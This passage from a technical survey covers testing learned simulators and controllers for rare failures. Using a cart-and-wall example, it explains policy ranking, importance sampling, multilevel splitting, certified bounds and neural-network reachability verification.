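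| Operation | Detection, recovery and reliability over time and across updates | No evidence |

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, as the cart experiments already showed for the first two levels. A good plan can still lead to a collision if the motor responds late. A controller that behaves well for 20 episodes may fail after a software update, or a sensor may start to drift without anyone noticing. The cart experiments did not test how quickly an operator would find a cart stuck against the wall.

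Under these levels, the earlier Wisconsin driving test counts as planning-level evidence because the model never drove the van, even though the recordings came from a real van and a real dummy.

A risk measure does not raise the level of the evidence. CVaR is model-level evidence when computed from prediction errors and behaviour-level evidence when computed from impact speeds in real episodes.

### Ranking policies with an inaccurate simulator

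An engineer can also use a simulator to choose between finished policies by running each in the simulator and keeping the one with the highest predicted return. The simulator then only needs to rank the policies correctly. If it underestimates every policy's return by 5, the ranking is still correct.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, make this precise. For a policy π with real return J(π) and predicted return Ĵ(π),

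J(π) − Ĵ(π) = E_π[b_π] / (1 − γ)

Here b_π is the simulator's error at one step, which combines its error in the reward with its discounted error in the value of the next state. E_π averages over the states and actions that π visits in the real system, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting the same equation for another policy μ gives the error in the predicted gap between them. For any function c of the state and action that stands for the error the policies share,

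|error in gap| ≤ (E_π|b_π − c| + E_μ|b_μ − c| + |E_π[c] − E_μ[c]|) / (1 − γ)

The bound is small when both policies' errors are close to c and c has a similar average over the states each policy visits. A constant error cancels. If the predicted gap is larger than the bound, the simulator has ranked the two policies correctly.

The mode-blind simulator's errors do not cancel in this way. It predicts a return of about 48 for a constant push right and 17.7 for a constant push left, and only the first prediction is wrong, because only that policy reaches the wall. The error in the gap is about 48, so any valid bound is larger than the predicted gap of 31 and certifies nothing. But the engineer could not have used the bound to discover the wall, because calculating it requires the real system's transition probabilities.

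Ariq and Ahmad tested the idea on two standard simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure. They used three learning algorithms to train 45 policies per task, then fitted an ensemble of five neural networks to 500,000 transitions. They ran each policy for 128 rollouts in the ensemble and 50 episodes in the original environment. The original environment is also a physics simulator, so the "real" episodes did not involve a physical robot.

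The rankings were good. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker, so the ensemble reversed about 2% of pairs for the cheetah and 10% for the walker. Its absolute predictions for the walker were worse. The highest predicted return was 136.5, while the highest real return was 171.0.

A simulator may rank policies well overall and still put the wrong one at the top. When Ariq and Ahmad increased the number of candidate walker policies from 8 to 32, the loss from choosing the policy the simulator ranked highest rose from 4.7% to 8.3% on their normalised scale. With more candidates, one is more likely to look best because of a favourable error. The loss did not rise for cheetah policies.

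### How much real interaction the audit needs

To catch such mistakes, Ariq and Ahmad propose an audit called RAVEL, which uses the simulator to choose which pairs of policies to compare first. It then runs both policies in a pair in the real environment from the same starting conditions, and uses the difference between their real and predicted results to correct the predicted gap between them. RAVEL eliminates a policy only when a confidence interval based on real episodes shows that another policy is better.

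Audits with 16 or 32 real episodes certified no decisions on either task. Audits with 64 certified 13.2% of decisions for the cheetah and none for the walker. The intervals contained the true gap more than 99% of the time, but they were usually too wide to separate the policies.

The interval formula explains why. If the error in the gap always lies between −B and B, the half-width after n audits of a pair is

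B × √(2 ln(2K(K − 1)N/δ) / n)

where K is the number of policies, N the maximum number of audits per pair and 1 − δ the confidence. For 32 policies, eight audits and 95% confidence, the half-width is about 1.8B. This is wider than B, the limit that the method assumes before any audit takes place. Reducing it to 0.1B would take nearly 3,800 audits of each pair. A less conservative interval could need far fewer, but the experiments did not test one.

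Using the same starting conditions for both policies did little to reduce the noise in Ariq and Ahmad's comparison. It changed the standard deviation by less than 3%, because different policies soon reach different states and encounter different errors there.

A small audit helped choose the walker policy, even without certifying anything. The loss fell from 6.9% with the simulator alone to 3.2% with 16 real episodes and 1.8% with 64. A standard method that used only real episodes did slightly worse with 16 (3.6%) but better with 64 (1.2%). The simulator is therefore most useful when real episodes are very scarce. The audit did not meet Ariq and Ahmad's preset target of halving the number of real episodes needed.

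They also continued training ten policies per task inside the fixed simulator. One cheetah policy's real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its predicted return rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9. The simulator had ranked the original policies well, but it was a poor guide to their performance after this further training. Audits with 16 or 32 episodes detected none of the failures in this experiment. Audits with 64 episodes detected two-thirds of the failures on the cheetah task and none on the walker task.

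### A correct ranking of unsafe policies

Ranking policies correctly does not show that any of them is safe. For example, suppose one policy pushes right constantly at full strength and another at 90% strength, both starting from position 0 with the wall at 8. The mode-blind simulator predicts returns of about 48 and 46. The real returns are about 0.019 and 0.018, because the stronger push reaches the wall slightly earlier and collects a tiny reward there for longer. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, but they hit the wall at speeds of about 5.5 and 5.2, and the safety requirement allows at most 1.

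Ranking policies by a safety cost instead of return would still show only which is safer, and even the safest may be unacceptable. The ranking becomes useful for safety if one policy has already met the requirement in real tests. Suppose at most one episode in 1,000 may include an impact at a speed above 1. By the earlier 3/r rule, about 3,000 real episodes without such an impact would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that one policy meets this limit. Any other policy with a lower probability of such an impact would then meet it too. The engineer would still need real evidence that the probability is lower, since the mode-blind simulator never predicts an impact.

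## Importance sampling for rare events

With the wall at position 10, only about one random rollout in 400 touches it, so a test that uses random rollouts spends nearly all its time on rollouts without contact. Importance sampling draws rollouts from an altered distribution, called the proposal, in which contacts are more common, then weights the results to correct for the change. An engineer can then estimate a failure probability or a tail measure such as CVaR from far fewer rollouts. However, if the proposal is poor, the estimate can be badly wrong and still look precise.

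### The weighted estimator

Let p(τ) be the probability of a rollout τ under ordinary random actions and q(τ) its probability under the proposal. Let A(τ) be 1 if the rollout touches the wall and 0 otherwise. The rarity r is the total probability of the rollouts that touch the wall, and multiplying and dividing by q(τ) leaves it unchanged:

r = Σ p(τ) A(τ) = Σ q(τ) × [p(τ) / q(τ)] × A(τ)

The expression on the right is an average under the proposal. The engineer can therefore draw N rollouts from q and calculate

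r̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(τᵢ) A(τᵢ), where w(τ) = p(τ) / q(τ)

For continuous states and actions, densities replace the probabilities and integrals replace the sums. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the proposal can generate every rollout that touches the wall and has positive probability under p. If it can't generate some of them, the estimate omits their share of r, no matter how many rollouts the engineer draws.

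The variance of the estimate is

Var(r̂) = (E_q[w²A] − r²) / N

In ordinary sampling every weight is 1, so the variance is r(1 − r)/N. A relative standard error of 10% then requires N = (1 − r)/(0.01r), which is about 41,600 rollouts for r = 0.0024. At eight seconds each, they would take about 92 hours on a real cart.

Now suppose an idealised proposal touches the wall in 30% of rollouts, and each of those rollouts has a weight of 0.008. The average is still 0.3 × 0.008 = 0.0024, but the engineer needs only 0.7/(0.3 × 0.01) ≈ 233 rollouts to reach 10% accuracy, which takes about half an hour. The number of impacts falls much less, from about 100 with ordinary sampling to about 70. Importance sampling mostly removes uneventful rollouts, so it helps less when each impact damages the machine.

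The best possible proposal is

q*(τ) = p(τ) A(τ) / r

Every rollout from q* touches the wall and has a weight of exactly r, so a single rollout is enough to determine r. Nobody can use q* directly, because it contains the unknown r, but it shows that a good proposal should produce failures in proportion to how likely they are in ordinary operation. A proposal that produces many atypical failures can give a worse estimate than ordinary sampling.

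### How weights multiply along a rollout

A rollout's probability is a product of the probabilities of its starting position, its actions and its next states. If the proposal changes only the actions, everything else cancels:

w(τ) = [p(a₀)/q(a₀)] × [p(a₁)/q(a₁)] × … × [p(a₇₉)/q(a₇₉)]

The engineer only needs to know how the test chose its actions, so the formula works on a real cart with unknown dynamics.

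Suppose the proposal pushes right with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 and leaves the strength of each push uniformly random. Each push right multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83, and each push left by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. A typical rollout with 48 pushes right and 32 left has a weight of 0.20.

The table compares this proposal with a stronger one. The table's values come from an approximate calculation that counts a rollout as a contact if the cart would finish at 10 or beyond on a clear track.

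| Chance of a push right | Rollouts with a contact | Average squared weight | Rollouts needed, compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 1 | the same |
| 60% | 8% | 26 | about a tenth |
| 70% | about half | 1.1 million | about the same |

Half the rollouts from the 70% proposal touch the wall, but it estimates r no better than ordinary sampling. A typical rollout from it has 56 pushes right and a weight of 0.0014. A rollout with only 45 pushes right has a weight of about 15, so if it touches the wall, it contributes as much to the estimate as 11,000 typical contacts. The estimate therefore depends on whether the sample happens to include a few such rollouts.

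The 70% proposal works very well for an acceptance test, which only has to find the wall. The chance that all 40 rollouts in a test miss a wall at 10 is less than one in a billion with this proposal, compared with 91% with ordinary rollouts. A proposal can therefore reliably expose a faulty simulator even if it is useless for estimating how often the fault appears.

The same problem appeared in an experiment on automatic braking. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) simulated a car following another at 70 km/h for 100 steps until the car in front stopped. The rear car braked only if its camera system detected the obstacle. A small neural network, trained on the detector's results for real traffic images, gave the probability of detection at each step.

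| Sampling method | Simulated crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | not available |
| Detector works half the time | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Learned proposal | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed 50% proposal caused the most crashes and had the smaller relative error (18% compared with 76%), but its estimate was 33 orders of magnitude lower. It made the detector fail even when the cars were far apart, which produced extremely unlikely crashes. Its estimate rose about 18,000-fold when the number of simulations increased from 100 to 1,000, so the small standard error at 100 simulations was misleading.

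Innes and Ramamoorthy could not check the learned proposal's estimate either, because ordinary sampling would take far too long. Their model also treats detections at successive steps as independent once the scene is known. A real detector that misses a car because of glare will probably miss it again a moment later, so the true crash probability could be far higher than 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### Learning a proposal in stages

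Innes and Ramamoorthy found their better proposal with the cross-entropy method, which also appeared earlier as a way to search for plans. For estimating probabilities, it works like this:

1. Run a batch of rollouts from the current proposal.
2. Keep the small share that came closest to failure. On the cart, these are the ones that went furthest right.
3. Adjust the proposal to make the kept rollouts more likely, giving each one its importance weight.
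4. Repeat with the new proposal until enough rollouts fail.
5. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and calculate the weighted estimate.

The stages are necessary because a first batch of 100 ordinary cart rollouts usually contains no contact with a wall at 10, so there is nothing to learn from. If the method can adjust only the chance of a push right, that chance would settle at about 64%, by the same approximate calculation as before.

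A proposal that depends on the state can do better. The braking proposal used the distance between the cars. It left the detector almost as accurate as before at long range and reduced the chance of detection only as the cars came close enough for a miss to matter. Learning it took ten stages of 100 simulations. The weights varied so much that Innes and Ramamoorthy raised them to the power 0.1 during learning to stop a few rollouts from dominating, but used the full weights for the final estimate.

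The method can miss a type of failure. If the early batches come close to only one type, later batches concentrate there. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that estimates become less stable when there are several separate failure regions.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting runs ordinary rollouts, copies those that make progress towards the event and continues the copies with fresh random actions. It does not change the action probabilities. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which uses splitting for a different purpose, credits the method to Kahn and Harris in 1951.

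Aguilar Martín's rarities for different wall positions show how it would work on the cart. A rollout touches a wall at some position exactly when it would reach that position on a clear track, so each rarity is also the probability of reaching a level:

| Level | Probability of reaching it | Probability, given the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3168 | 0.317 |
| 4 | 0.1352 | 0.427 |
| 6 | 0.0439 | 0.325 |
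| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.260 |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.211 |

The entries in the last column again multiply to 0.0024. None of them is small, so each is easy to estimate. If the stages were independent, about 1,200 rollouts per level, or 6,000 in all, would give a relative standard error of 10%. Many of these rollouts would also be short, since a copy starts partway through.

More copies reduce the variance but take longer to run. According to *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026), Glasserman and colleagues suggested in a 1999 analysis keeping the number of rollouts steady from level to level. About a quarter of the rollouts that reach 6 go on to reach 8, so the engineer would continue each one that reaches 8 as four copies.

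Adaptive versions choose the levels from the results instead of fixing them in advance. They still need a score for progress towards the event, as *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) describes for pricing financial products. For the cart, a score that includes speed is better than position alone, because a fast cart at 5 may be more likely to reach the wall than a slow one at 6. With a poor score, the method copies runs that are less likely to reach the event. Too few samples at any level can also make the product of the level probabilities inaccurate, according to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025).

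Splitting is much better suited to simulation than to a real cart because it requires copying rollouts. A simulator can store a state and return to it, but on a real cart, someone would have to bring the machine back to the same position at the same speed before each copy.

### Neural bridge sampling

A fixed level treats a rollout that falls just short of it as a complete failure to progress. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the levels with a gradual change. Let f(x) be a safety score, such as the smallest distance between two cars, and let an accident be any case with f(x) at or below γ. Distribution number k is proportional to

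ρₖ(x) = p(x) × exp(−βₖ × max(f(x) − γ, 0))

When β₀ = 0, ρ is the ordinary distribution p. As β grows, ρ shrinks for safe cases but stays equal to p for accidents.

Let Zₖ be the total of ρₖ over all x, so Z₀ = 1. Bridge sampling estimates the change from one total to the next with samples from both distributions:

Zₖ₊₁ / Zₖ = Eₖ[√(ρₖ₊₁/ρₖ)] / Eₖ₊₁[√(ρₖ/ρₖ₊₁)]

Multiplying these ratios gives the last total. The accident probability is that total multiplied by the share of accidents among the final samples.

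The neural part is an invertible network that reshapes the space of cases so the sampler can move through it more easily. The sampler also follows the gradient of the safety score towards more dangerous cases. This is efficient when the score changes smoothly, but the gradient can't guide the sampler to an accident if the score doesn't change as cases get closer to it.

### An accident region that the proposal misses

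Suppose a gust hits a parked cart. The gust's strength X has a standard normal distribution, where positive values mean a push to the right. A gust of 4 or more sends the cart into a wall, and a gust of −3 or less sends it over a drop. The probabilities are 0.000032 for the wall and 0.00135 for the drop, for a total of about 0.00138.

An engineer who knows only about the wall shifts the gusts to the right by sampling them from a normal distribution centred on 4. With 10,000 samples, the weighted estimate of the accident probability will be about 0.000032, with a relative standard error of 2%. The true probability is about 44 times higher, even though the small standard error makes the estimate look excellent.

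The estimator is still unbiased, because a normal distribution centred on 4 can produce a value below −3. It does so about once in 800 billion samples, and a gust of exactly −3 would have a weight of about 485 million. The average over all possible experiments is correct only because it includes these extremely rare samples. In any practical experiment, they are missing from both the estimate and its standard error.

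*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. As accidents get rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error measured from the samples stays modest with high probability. So collecting data until the reported error is small does not protect against a missing region. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger in tests for harmful language-model outputs. A proposal may produce more of the rare outputs and still cover too few of the likely ones among them.

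A defensive mixture draws a fraction α of its samples from the biased distribution and the rest from the ordinary one. The weight is then

w = p / (αq + (1 − α)p) ≤ 1/(1 − α)

With α = 0.5, no weight can exceed 2. In the gust example, about seven of the 10,000 samples would now fall in the drop region, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.1%. The estimate would average about 0.00138, with a relative standard error of nearly 40%. This is less precise than an estimate with a 2% error, but the engineer would learn that something dangerous happens on the left.

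If the test chooses between the two distributions again at every step of a rollout, each step multiplies the weight by at most 2, but over 80 steps the weight can reach about 10²⁴. Innes and Ramamoorthy raise this objection to defensive sampling in sequential problems. Choosing once per rollout keeps the whole weight below 2, provided the engineer calculates it from both distributions with the formula above.

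The ordinary half of the mixture is only about as likely to find a missed region as an ordinary test half the size. That was enough to find the drop, where seven samples were expected. If the drop required a gust of −4, the chance of seeing it in 10,000 samples from the mixture would be about 15%.

### What a certified upper bound adds

Overestimating an accident probability is usually safer than underestimating it. Arief and colleagues therefore designed Deep-PrAE to estimate an upper bound on the probability instead of the probability itself. Their guarantee limits the chance that the estimate falls below the true value by more than a chosen relative amount.

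Deep-PrAE starts with tested cases labelled safe or dangerous and a neural network that separates them. It then moves the network's threshold until every case classified as safe lies below some tested safe case in every coordinate. This enlarges the predicted danger region until it contains the true one, provided that increasing a coordinate never makes a dangerous case safe.

The next step finds the region's dominating points, the most likely dangerous case in each part of the region. In the gust example these are 4 and −3. The search starts with the most likely dangerous case overall, sets aside the part of the region it accounts for, and repeats until none of the region remains. The proposal is a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point, so it covers the whole predicted region.

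For gusts to the right alone, if a test shows that a gust of 3.5 is safe, the method can treat everything stronger as dangerous, which gives an upper bound of about 0.00023. The true probability is 0.000032, so the bound is valid but about seven times too high. Another test showing that 3.9 is safe would lower it to 0.000048. A poor classifier also loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

The condition on the coordinates is strong. The two-sided gust violates it because increasing X can change the outcome from going over the drop to staying safe. If an engineer applied the method to X anyway, then after a safe test at 3.5 it would classify every weaker gust as safe, including those that send the cart over the drop. Treating left and right gusts as separate problems and adding the bounds would solve this, but only an engineer who suspects danger on the left would think to do it. The certificate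 prevents errors in learning a region of the expected shape, but it can't show that the region has that shape.

### Tests of driving systems and robots

Choosing a good proposal distribution requires information about failures, but a reliable system rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore used failures recorded during the agent's training, from earlier and weaker versions of it. They trained a network on this data to predict f(x), the probability that an agent would fail from starting condition x.

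To search for a failure, their method draws many starting conditions and runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability. The results were far better than random testing:

| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random | Episodes, with predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

These are medians over five agents per task. Rerunning starting conditions that had caused failures in training was a reasonable alternative for the humanoid, but it still took a median of about 10,000 episodes.

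To estimate failure probability, Uesato and colleagues sampled starting conditions in proportion to p(x)√f(x), where p(x) is the normal distribution of starts and f(x) is the predicted probability of failure. The square root appears because the same start can lead to failure in one episode and not in another. A start that is four times as likely to fail should therefore have its sampling rate raised only twice as much. An inaccurate f makes the estimate noisier but not biased, as long as f is above zero wherever failure is possible. On the humanoid, a reliable estimate would otherwise have taken more computation than training, and this method reduced it to a practical amount. The method depends on the weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final one, so it could miss a new kind of failure.

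Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied importance sampling to the traffic around an automated car. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at selected moments and used importance weights to recover ordinary accident rates. Most moments on the road are uneventful, so they removed these from the training data and connected the critical moments. They tested a real automated car on physical tracks with simulated traffic around it, and reported evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. Their weights depend on a model of how people normally drive, and an error in that model would change the estimated accident rate without causing any visible problem in the test.

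More recent work has moved to commercial systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two learned search methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random testing found none. Finding failures helps with debugging, but a list of them does not show how often they would happen on the road.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses the Go2 robot to show why estimation is hard. At a failure rate of 0.00036, ordinary testing needs about 2,800 rollouts for each failure and about 280,000 for a hundred. If the physical robot failed equally often, 50 real trials would have less than a 2% chance of showing any failures. The method uses a mixture proposal and multiplies the weights at each step, so it is also subject to weight growth along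 a rollout.

### Certifying a set of starting conditions

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that holds for a finite number of samples, a guarantee that an estimate and its standard error do not provide. A viable initial set is a set of starting conditions from which a controller meets its specification. If an engineer calculates the set with a simplified model, some of those starting conditions may fail under more accurate dynamics.

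Their procedure explores the set and fits a region around the starts that fail. It then draws a fraction α of the test starts from this region and the rest from the whole set. For N samples, the failure probability is at most

Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

with confidence 1 − β. Z̄ is the weighted share of failures, and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The last term contains the largest possible weight, 1/(1 − α), so the formula needs a defensive mixture.

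In one experiment, a car had to brake behind another. The simplified model assumed that the car could brake at 8 m/s², but the test dynamics allowed only 3 m/s². About 0.85% of the starts then led to a collision, and nearly all of these were close to the edge of the set. The weighted bound approached this value faster than a standard bound from ordinary samples.

The gain was much smaller for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. With a million samples and β set to one in a million, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the standard bound 0.0143, while the true value was about 0.0137. The fitted region missed some of the failures. These failures were also not very rare, so the experiment provides little evidence about events like a one-in-a-million crash.

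The bound can be looser than the one from ordinary sampling when a test is small and finds no failures. For α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, it is about 17/N when no failures are found, compared with 3/N for ordinary sampling. An engineer who has time for 1,000 rollouts and little idea where the failures are would do better with ordinary sampling.

### Sampling in a simulator and on the real system

All these guarantees apply to the system that produces the rollouts, so a search inside a simulator can't find a transition that the simulator lacks. In the mode-blind simulator, the estimated impact probability is zero with a standard error of zero, whatever the proposal distribution. Splitting would bring the simulated cart to position 10 many times, but the cart would keep going each time.

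The "true" dynamics in Dietrich and colleagues' experiments are also a simulation. Their bounds show how the starting set performs under that simulation, and someone still has to compare the simulation with the real vehicle.

The engineer can still use a learned simulator to choose what to test by searching it for useful action sequences, then run those on the real cart and compare the results with the predictions. The importance weights depend only on how the actions were chosen, so they stay correct even if the simulator is wrong. A bad simulator makes the test less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the proposal distribution can generate every relevant action sequence.

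Planning with the mode-blind simulator would produce an excellent test, a constant push right, because the simulator's error makes that plan look attractive. This approach would not reveal which test to run for an error that makes no plan look attractive.

### Letting a planner choose the test

Aguilar Martín tested a similar idea on Beacon, the small game in which a faulty program passed 2,000 random play-throughs and then lost every match. Each player has one of two hidden types and must make eight safe moves before guessing the other player's type. Each turn offers two moves, one safe and one that loses immediately. The program's only error concerns the final guess.

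Two random players both survive to the final round about once in 65,536 games, so there is a 97% chance that none of 2,000 random games reaches it. A competent planner reaches it every time. Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a planner that used the true rules. The test then found 4 errors in 8,190 checks and rejected the program.

In other games, a competent planner may reach the error only sometimes, and Aguilar Martín proves a bound for the general case. Suppose each of N test games comes from the reference planner with probability λ, and a program fixed beforehand passes them all. Then with confidence 1 − δ, at most

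ln(1/δ) / (λN)

of the reference planner's games would expose an error. One reference game in 2,000 makes λN equal to 1, and the 95% bound is about 3, which is no use for a probability. About 300 reference games are needed to bring it down to 1%. The bound also covers only the chosen planner, and a different competent player might reach other errors.

Aguilar Martín also tried a search that needed no reference planner. It explored the deepest states of the game tree first and found the error after 17 states. Beacon is unusually easy to search this way because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving only one branch to follow. In most games the number of branches would grow exponentially.

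A trusted reference is easy to get in a game, where the tester already has the rules. In physical control, a planner with the true dynamics would require the accurate simulator that the engineer is trying to obtain. A human operator or an older controller could serve as the reference instead. An operator could drive 300 eight-second rollouts in an afternoon, but the bound would then apply only to the places where that operator drives.

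In the cart example, even a perfect reference would miss the wall. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the planner with the true equations touched the wall in none of its 20 episodes at any wall position. It evaluated pushing right, predicted the impact and went left instead. Adding its rollouts to the acceptance test would therefore still give the mode-blind simulator a perfect score.

The planner that uses the candidate simulator reaches the wall in its first real episode. This may cause a full-speed impact unless the engineer tries a slow push first. On the cart, this one episode is more useful than the standard 40 random rollouts.

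Rollouts from the candidate simulator's own planner would not find every error. Suppose the simulator wrongly contains a wall at −3. Its planner would never try to reach the reward on the left, so its rollouts might never contradict the invented wall. The reference planner would drive straight through that position and expose the mistake. An engineer who can run both kinds of rollout should do so, since the candidate's planner tests the successes the simulator predicts and the reference planner tests those it wrongly rules out.

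## Formal verification inside a learned model

Sampling always leaves some rollouts untested, however well an engineer chooses them. Formal verification covers every rollout at once, by mathematical proof. The engineer specifies the permitted starting states S₀, the permitted disturbances D and a set U of unsafe states. For a simulator f̂ and a controller π, the claim to prove is:

for every s₀ in S₀ and every d₀, …, d_(T−1) in D, the states s_(t+1) = f̂(s_t, π(s_t), d_t) stay outside U from step 0 to step T

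A disturbance is anything the controller doesn't choose, such as a gust. An engineer who wants a result that holds for every possible controller can treat the action as a disturbance too.

A million random simulations with no violations give a weaker result than a proof. By the 3/r rule, they show with 95% confidence that at most about three runs in a million break the requirement. A proof rules out even these rare violations for the starts and disturbances it covers, regardless of how often each occurs. Both results describe the simulator, not the real machine. The word "verified" can mislead here, because Aguilar Martín's companion paper uses it for programs that reproduced a random sample, which is a test, not a proof.

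### Reachable sets

The reachable set at a step contains every state the system can be in at that step. To calculate it, an engineer starts with all the permitted starting states, applies the simulator to each one with every permitted input, and repeats this on the resulting states. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the requirement holds through the last step calculated.

The cart starts at rest between −0.5 and 0.5, and its action can be anything from −1 to 1. Its first equation simplifies to v′ = 0.97v + 0.3a. Applying both equations to whole intervals gives:

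| Step | Velocity | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.53 to 0.53 |
| 2 | −0.591 to 0.591 | −0.589 to 0.589 |

The highest velocity at step 2 is 0.97 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.591, and the highest position is 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.591 = 0.589. Repeating the calculation gives a highest position of 7.73 at step 24 and 8.27 at step 25. So no sequence of pushes can bring the cart to position 8 in the first 2.4 seconds, which random rollouts could not prove, however many were run.

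Each pair of intervals describes a rectangle of positions and velocities, some of which are unreachable in combination. At step 1 the rectangle includes position 0.53 with velocity −0.3, although a cart with that velocity cannot be beyond 0.47. Verification tools use such over-approximations because the exact set is usually too hard to calculate. If the larger set avoids the unsafe states, so does the true one. If it overlaps them, the result is inconclusive, since the overlap may contain only unreachable states. Sampling, by contrast, produces only reachable states but misses some of them.

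### How over-approximation grows

If a controller brakes the cart with a = −0.5v, the velocity equation becomes v′ = 0.82v, so the cart loses 18% of its speed at every step.

An interval calculation that handles v and a separately gives a very different answer. If v is between −0.5 and 0.5, then a is between −0.25 and 0.25, and the calculation puts the new velocity between −0.56 and 0.56. Reaching the upper end would require the controller to push right on a cart already moving right, which it never does. Because the calculation ignores how a depends on v, its interval grows by 12% per step while the true one shrinks.

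After ten steps, the calculated velocity range is ±1.55 and the true range is ±0.07. From step 7 onwards, an engineer could not prove that the speed stays below 1, although the cart never exceeds 0.5.

Keeping the formula 0.82v instead of two separate ranges removes the problem here. For nonlinear systems, tools keep linear expressions wherever they can and bound the remaining error with an interval. They can also split the starting set into smaller boxes and analyze each one separately. Halving every dimension produces 4 boxes for the cart's two state variables, but 4,096 for a system with 12 and about 5 × 10²¹ for one with 72, so tools have to choose which dimensions to split.

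### Proving properties of a neural network

The simulator, the controller or both may be neural networks. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A solver can analyze such a network exactly. The engineer writes the network's equations as constraints, adds the constraint that the requirement fails, and uses the solver to search for a state that satisfies them all. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the requirement holds.

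Each ReLU whose input could have either sign creates two cases, so 20 such ReLUs create about a million combinations. Solvers can skip many of these. However, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that solver-based methods usually scale poorly, partly because they make little use of parallel computation on graphics processors.

The verifier in their tutorial, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation instead. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, then

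αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier works back from the network's output to its input, replacing each nonlinear unit with its lines. This produces a linear bound on the output, and the minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find. The whole pass takes about as long as calculating a gradient.

For example, suppose a small network outputs y = z − ReLU(z), with z between −1 and 1. The true output lies between −1 and 0, but treating the two terms as separate intervals gives −2 to 1. Linear bounds are tighter. The upper line ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2 gives y ≥ (z − 1)/2 ≥ −1, and the lower line ReLU(z) ≥ αz with α = 1 gives y ≤ 0. These bounds are exact, but they depend on the choice of α, since α = 0 would give an upper limit of 1. In larger networks, the bounds usually remain somewhat loose.

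If the bounds are inconclusive, α,β-CROWN splits the input box and computes new bounds for each part, a method called branch and bound. In a smaller box, more of the ReLUs have inputs of only one sign, so they are linear and the bounds are tighter. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The tool also searches for counterexamples by following gradients towards a violation. It reports "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown", which is not evidence for or against safety.

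### Repeated prediction

Proving a property of one prediction is much easier than proving it of a rollout, because in a rollout each output of the simulator becomes its next input. One option is to join a copy of the network for each step and bound the copies together. For a network with three hidden layers of 96 units, ten steps involve 2,880 hidden units. The alternative is to calculate a set that encloses the possible outputs after each step and use it as the next input, which is faster but carries each step's overestimate into the next.

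*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) compared the two options on a network of this size over ten steps, starting from 128 random sets. The paper's tool, DiffReach, used the step-by-step approach. It was about 100 times faster than joint bounding, and the sets it computed were only slightly larger. The network had random weights, so the comparison measures the tool's speed but gives little evidence of how hard trained models are to verify.

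They also tested trained models. In one task, a robot arm pushed a T-shaped block while avoiding a forbidden region. The simulator had five state variables (three for the block and two for the pusher) and three layers of 96 units. On a real Kuka arm, the planner calculated reachable sets and new plans about ten times a second, although this evaluation was only qualitative. The learned planning model for a quadrotor had two layers of 64 units and predicted only the three position coordinates.

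The paper's largest tests had many more state variables:

| System | State variables | Horizon | Run time | Width compared with 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six linked quadrotors | 72 | 100 steps (2 s) | 0.20 s | 1.4 times, in position |
| Ten-joint arm | 40 | 100 steps (1 s) | 0.05 s | 1.8 and 2.0 times, at the arm's tip |
| Ten-joint arm, 512 splits | 40 | 100 steps (1 s) | 0.39 s | 1.5 and 1.4 times, at the arm's tip |

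These run times are impressive, but Shen and Chou describe both systems by their physics, not with learned simulators. The table therefore doesn't show that anyone can verify a neural simulator with 72 state variables this quickly.

Longer horizons were harder for one of the two quadrotor calculations. The next table gives the median volume of the calculated set divided by the volume found by dense sampling:

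| Horizon | Learned planning model | Neural controller | Neural controller, 8 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
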